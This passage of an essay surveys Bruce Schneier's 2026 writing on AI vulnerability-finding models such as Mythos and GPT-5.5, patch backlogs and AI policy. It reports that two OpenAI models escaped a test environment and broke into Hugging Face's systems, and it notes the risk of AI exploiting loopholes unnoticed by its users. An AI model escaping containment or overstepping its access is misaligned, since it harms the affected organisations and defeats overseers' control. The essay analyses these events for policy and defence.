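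OpenAI and Anthropic have begun sharing their tools. Both gave Mozilla free access to their models, and Anthropic's scanner is free for open-source projects. The companies are paying to find vulnerabilities, but maintainers such as pancake still have to fix them.

### Sorting systems by what defenders can do

Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think the answer differs from system to system. They sort systems by whether anyone can patch them and by how easily a defender can *verify* a flaw, meaning confirm that it is real.

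| Kind of system | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify and patch | Phones, browsers, ordinary web applications in the cloud | Test continuously with AI and update quickly |
| Easy to verify, hard or impossible to patch | Fridges, thermostats, industrial equipment | Put it behind a restrictive firewall that somebody keeps up to date |
| Hard to verify | Cloud platforms made of thousands of interacting services | Make activity traceable, give each part only the access it needs, and have AI agents try suspected exploits repeatedly on the real system |

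They leave the difficulty of finding a flaw out of the remedies, which makes sense if AI is going to find most flaws anyway. Their answer to who gains is "The defense eventually, probably", especially in the top row. Nearly all the good news of 2026 comes from that row. Josh Aas of ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the web security service Let's Encrypt, wrote in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI reports to open-source projects had gone from mostly worthless in 2025 to mostly good, though they still often misjudge how serious or exploitable a flaw is. Such mistakes are a nuisance in a single program, where a developer can run a test, but a much bigger problem in the bottom row.

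### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson is gloomier. In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that computer security experts had told him it is much easier to find and use holes in insecure systems than to patch them. He expects that for perhaps a few years attackers will be able to hack most software cheaply, and that companies and customers will respond by using less of it.

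Schneier conceded in the same May essay that attack seems easier than repair. His forecast could still be right, because a patch lasts. Suppose another invented program has 1,000 flaws and new code adds 20 a month. If its developers fix 50 a month, the total falls by 30 a month and reaches zero in under three years, even if each repair costs ten times as much as an exploit. If they can afford only 10 repairs a month, the total rises for as long as they keep writing code. So Hanson's objection is decisive only where repair is too expensive for developers to keep up with new flaws. That may be true of a lot of software, but Schneier doesn't estimate how much.

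Hanson doesn't reject the long-run forecast. He thinks companies will use AI to help rewrite their programs with more secure designs, and that this will take time. Mozilla has some evidence that redesign works. After researchers escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with shared templates in the browser's privileged code, Mozilla's engineers made the templates unchangeable. The AI models later tried that route repeatedly and failed. But Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code in a safer language.

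### Loopholes and ciphers

Even if software becomes very secure, Schneier expects attackers to turn to the people who use it and to loopholes in other systems of rules. Tax codes, for example, have unintended flaws that accountants exploit. In 2021 he expected defenders to benefit in the long run in those systems too, but by May 2026 he thought the results would be "much worse than insecure computers." A software company can issue a patch in days, while a country usually takes years to amend its tax law, and the people who profit from a loophole lobby to keep it. His example was the American carried interest loophole, which investment managers have used for decades despite several administrations' attempts to close it.

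A permanent patch does little for defenders if nobody is willing to write it or knows that it is needed. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from a talk he gave in August, Schneier worried most about an AI that exploits a loophole by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. He compared this with Volkswagen's engine software, which cheated on emissions tests for years before it was caught. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the cheating, but an AI's users might not realize that it had exploited a loophole.

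Schneier's confidence about software itself also varied. In May he wrote that the "endgame" gives defenders the advantage, but on June 2, in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, he wrote that it was unclear who would win in a world of instant software. The June view is more consistent with his own list of unknowns.

In the June piece he also wrote that "AI isn't advancing cryptography." He was contrasting computer security, where the advantage can change overnight, with cryptography, where adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no work for the defender. He was describing the field as it stood that June, not making a forecast. Weaknesses in cryptography matter to his argument about patches because they can be harder to repair than ordinary bugs. As Geer pointed out in 2014, two computers can stop using a broken cipher only if both already have another one built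 in.

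## What did he make of the 2026 models, and what does he want done?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that build or run important software so they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It moved quickly because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

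### Two figures from the launch

Schneier and the computer security researcher David Lie wrote *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay for The Globe and Mail. Citing Anthropic's figures, they said Mythos had turned a set of vulnerabilities it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had produced two.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the original account, describes a narrower result. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had already patched them. Opus 4.6 then wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. All 181 successes were on the same set of flaws, and because the test left out Firefox's sandbox, none would have been enough to take over an ordinary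 user's computer. The comparison is still striking, because attackers can't skip writing the exploit and the older model almost always failed at it.

The second figure comes from Anthropic's contractors, who reviewed 198 of Mythos's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete, since Anthropic had not published how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

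### Publicity and danger

On April 13 Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. In the same post he wrote that the people panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. The new models could write exploits without human help and combine several flaws in one attack.

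In May Schneier suggested that Anthropic had held Mythos back because it was expensive to run and the company didn't seem to have the resources for a general release. He added that hinting at secret capabilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation. He gave no evidence for either claim, and two weeks earlier he and Barath Raghavan had reported the capacity theory only as something that "some speculate." In June Anthropic released Fable, a constrained version of Mythos. The release is consistent with both Schneier's explanation and Anthropic's, since the company could have found more computing power or finished the safeguards it said it was waiting for.

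Schneier thought that other models could already do much the same, which made the announcement less impressive and the situation worse. Keeping Anthropic's model private would remove most of the danger only if no one else could build one like it.

Schneier and Raghavan called Mythos "a real but incremental step" and warned about *shifting baselines*, the tendency to overlook a huge change because it comes in small steps. They argued that a model from the previous year might have found the same flaws, but no model from five years earlier could have. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Mythos because it was only slightly better than its predecessors, but it doesn't show that Mythos was only slightly better. For that claim, Schneier relied mostly on two comparisons with other models.

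### What Aisle tested

The first comparison came from Aisle, a Czech company that sells a system for finding flaws with a mix of models and so has an interest in showing that nobody needs Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, cut out the relevant code, explained what it did, and asked small, cheap models to assess it in a single request. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

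Aisle told its models where to look, and recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

They also had trouble recognizing safe code. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six models the patched version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. The models wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Patched code that closely resembles flawed code is a hard case, but even a low error rate matters in a large program. If a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones produces about 100 false alarms.

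Fort acknowledges that he did not test discovery in whole codebases. He argues that the *harness*, the ordinary software that selects the model's input and gives it tools, can narrow the search and filter out mistakes. Fort's later *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives some evidence for this, counting three officially recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities for Aisle and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. But Aisle has used many models, including Anthropic's, so this is evidence that a good system can keep up with Mythos on one project, and weaker evidence about cheap models.

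Schneier overstated the result. In April he wrote that Aisle had replicated the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. In July he wrote that it had done so with a cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, but the April experiment used no harness. The gap also weakens his April claim that cheap models could already find flaws easily enough to give defenders an advantage.

### Was GPT-5.5 as good?

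The second comparison is stronger. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Schneier repeated the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) finding that the publicly available GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference is weak evidence that Mythos is better. But Mythos also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In both simulations the attacker starts inside a small network that nobody is defending, so they test the ability to carry out an attack more than the ability to find new software flaws.

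On June 8 Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader rightly objected that Schneier couldn't claim to know this while also complaining that Anthropic was withholding the data. The evidence supports saying that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos, at least at first, and that public models could do much of the same work.

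### Many flaws, few repairs

Anthropic reported its first results on May 22 in its *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The company said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The project's successes included the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

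The update partly answered the question about false alarms. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the reported flaws rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. That is a good rate, but it covers only reports that had already passed the model's own final check. The severity ratings were less accurate than in April. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws as high or critical and downgraded the rest, nearly a third.

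Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, but they had patched only 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found this weird, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected to being asked to trust the company.

Anthropic had offered a more ordinary explanation. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had barely begun. Some patches appear without an announcement, so Anthropic may have missed them. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses that used a public Claude model on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them also control the code.

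Later patch counts weaken the 90-day explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, put the number of confirmed patches at 97 on May 22, counting flaws of every severity. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck, a security vendor, counted 202. By then Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, and 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Between the two counts, confirmed patches rose by roughly 30 a month. At that pace, the remaining reports would take almost six years to fix. The counts probably miss some quiet fixes, but they would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

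### What he asked for in April and June

Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to restrict the release and let the largest vendors patch first. But they objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems would be defended first, and said fifty organizations couldn't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Models work best on software like their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weaker on medical devices and industrial controls, where an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for that weakness.

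They called for independent audits under internationally coordinated rules, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. One reader pointed out that they hadn't mentioned the risks of wider access, for example if professors shared the model with their students. That is a fair objection to the third proposal, but it hardly affects the other two, which would give few additional people access to the model.

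Anthropic released Fable on June 9, and three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it shut the model off for everyone. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), Schneier argued that a ban could only delay the problem, because he expected other leading models to be at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. The delay would help only if the world used it to agree on what to do, and he saw no mechanism for that.

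He proposed instead a public option for AI, in which the government would fund open-source models whose origins and biases are known, and open-source harnesses that balance capability with safety. This would let outsiders examine choices that companies now keep secret. It would do little to stop attackers, who could download a public harness and remove its limits. Schneier himself says a good harness lets a cheap model match an expensive one, so a public program could also help attackers.

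The government later revoked its controls. In their CyberScoop article *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET agreed with Schneier that such controls can only be temporary. They were more worried that the government had cut resources for its own cybersecurity agency, CISA, and was leaving AI companies to fill the gap. They argued that companies can find flaws and write patches, but somebody still has to install them safely in fragile, understaffed systems that can never be switched off.

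### "Attempts at control are futile"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier responded on July 30 in Foreign Policy with *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. The subheading reads "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense."

In the essay, Schneier listed limits on who may use a model, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, compulsory kill switches and a pause in research, and called them all futile. Most such measures stop at a country's borders and don't reach models that people run on their own computers. He pointed to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released and that he considered a rival to the best American ones. He wrote that such a model can't have guardrails.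 More precisely, its makers can train it to refuse requests, but they can't stop users from retraining it.

Schneier also argued that safeguards were hurting defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in, it first turned to American models, which blocked the work. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish launching an attack from responding to one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Schneier guessed, without offering evidence, that Hugging Face's French origins had kept it out of the special-access programs.

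He concluded that any regulation had to be global, which seemed impossible, and that in the meantime defenders needed the best AI available. He asked the US government to make clear that it would not ban models with advanced cyber capabilities.

This is partly consistent with what he wrote in April. Audits, published figures and research access aren't on his July list of futile controls, and in both months he wanted more defenders to have the best models. But he changed his mind about restricted release. In April he and Lie called early access for major vendors sensible. In June he still allowed that a delay might be useful, but in July he included "limiting models to a select group of users" among the things that don't work. By then he had also lost hope for the international coordination that the April proposals depended on.

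Schneier still saw a role for national law. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, published in November, he argued that a company should answer for what its model produces, and he discussed the break-in at Hugging Face as an act that nobody at OpenAI had explicitly chosen. A country can impose that kind of liability on companies in its jurisdiction without a worldwide agreement.

### What delay can buy

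Carlini and colleagues argued for restricted access when Mythos was announced. They agreed with Schneier that defenders should gain in the long run, but thought attackers could gain first if AI companies released such models carelessly. A head start would let defenders begin repairing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Firefox is the best evidence for this, since Mozilla made its repairs while Mythos was still restricted. Even a lead of a few months is valuable to an organization that can work that fast. Open-source projects that have patched so few of the reported flaws gain much less from the same few months. "Futile" is therefore too strong a word for a temporary restriction, though Schneier is right that restricting access can't be a permanent solution.

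The restriction also hurts defenders outside Project Glasswing. In October Anthropic expanded its separate Cyber Verification Program, which already let approved security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models, and Glasswing's members will move into one of the tiers. This answers part of Schneier's complaint, but only for organizations that are approved before they are attacked.

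Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, drew a different lesson from the July incident. In *Helen Toner*, a commentary for Fortune, Toner (2026) pointed out that the public knew about it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No existing rule on advanced AI models would have required them to tell even the government. Policy had concentrated on testing models before release, but one of the models involved was an unreleased model in internal use. She suggested testing the best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the longer term, she wanted to consider incident reporting and resident examiners, like the regulators who work inside major banks.

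Schneier's reasons for calling control futile don't apply to her proposal. The United States can require an American company to report what its own models have done, even if Chinese open-weight models are available. Incident reporting is also close to the compulsory disclosure that he and Lie had asked for in April. It wouldn't stop an attack, but it would let other companies learn from it and would supply some of the data that Schneier kept complaining he didn't have.

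### Advice for organizations

Much of Schneier's practical advice is conventional, including most of the remedies he and Raghavan proposed for different kinds of system. They add that documentation is becoming more valuable, because an AI agent looking for bugs can use it as a new programmer would. They also say that standard tools and libraries make code easier for both people and AI to check.

He also contributed to *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a free guide for security chiefs that several industry groups produced within days of the Mythos announcement. According to MEA Tech Watch's *SANS Institute, Cloud Security Alliance, [un]prompted, and OWASP GenAI Security Project Release* (2026), the guide contains a list of risks, 11 priority actions and material for briefing company boards. Cyber Builders' summary of the guide and another brief includes recommendations to use AI agents throughout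 security work and make VulnOps a permanent function. Schneier called the guidance "largely correct" and told organizations to prepare for zero-day exploits to become commonplace.

In *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, Joyce (2026) endorses the guide's comparison with Y2K, the date-handling bug that programmers around the world worked to fix before January 1, 2000. The comparison works as a call for a large, coordinated effort, but the Y2K teams knew what kind of bug they were looking for and when they had to finish. An organization preparing for AI-driven attacks has no such deadline, and each better model may find flaws the last one missed.
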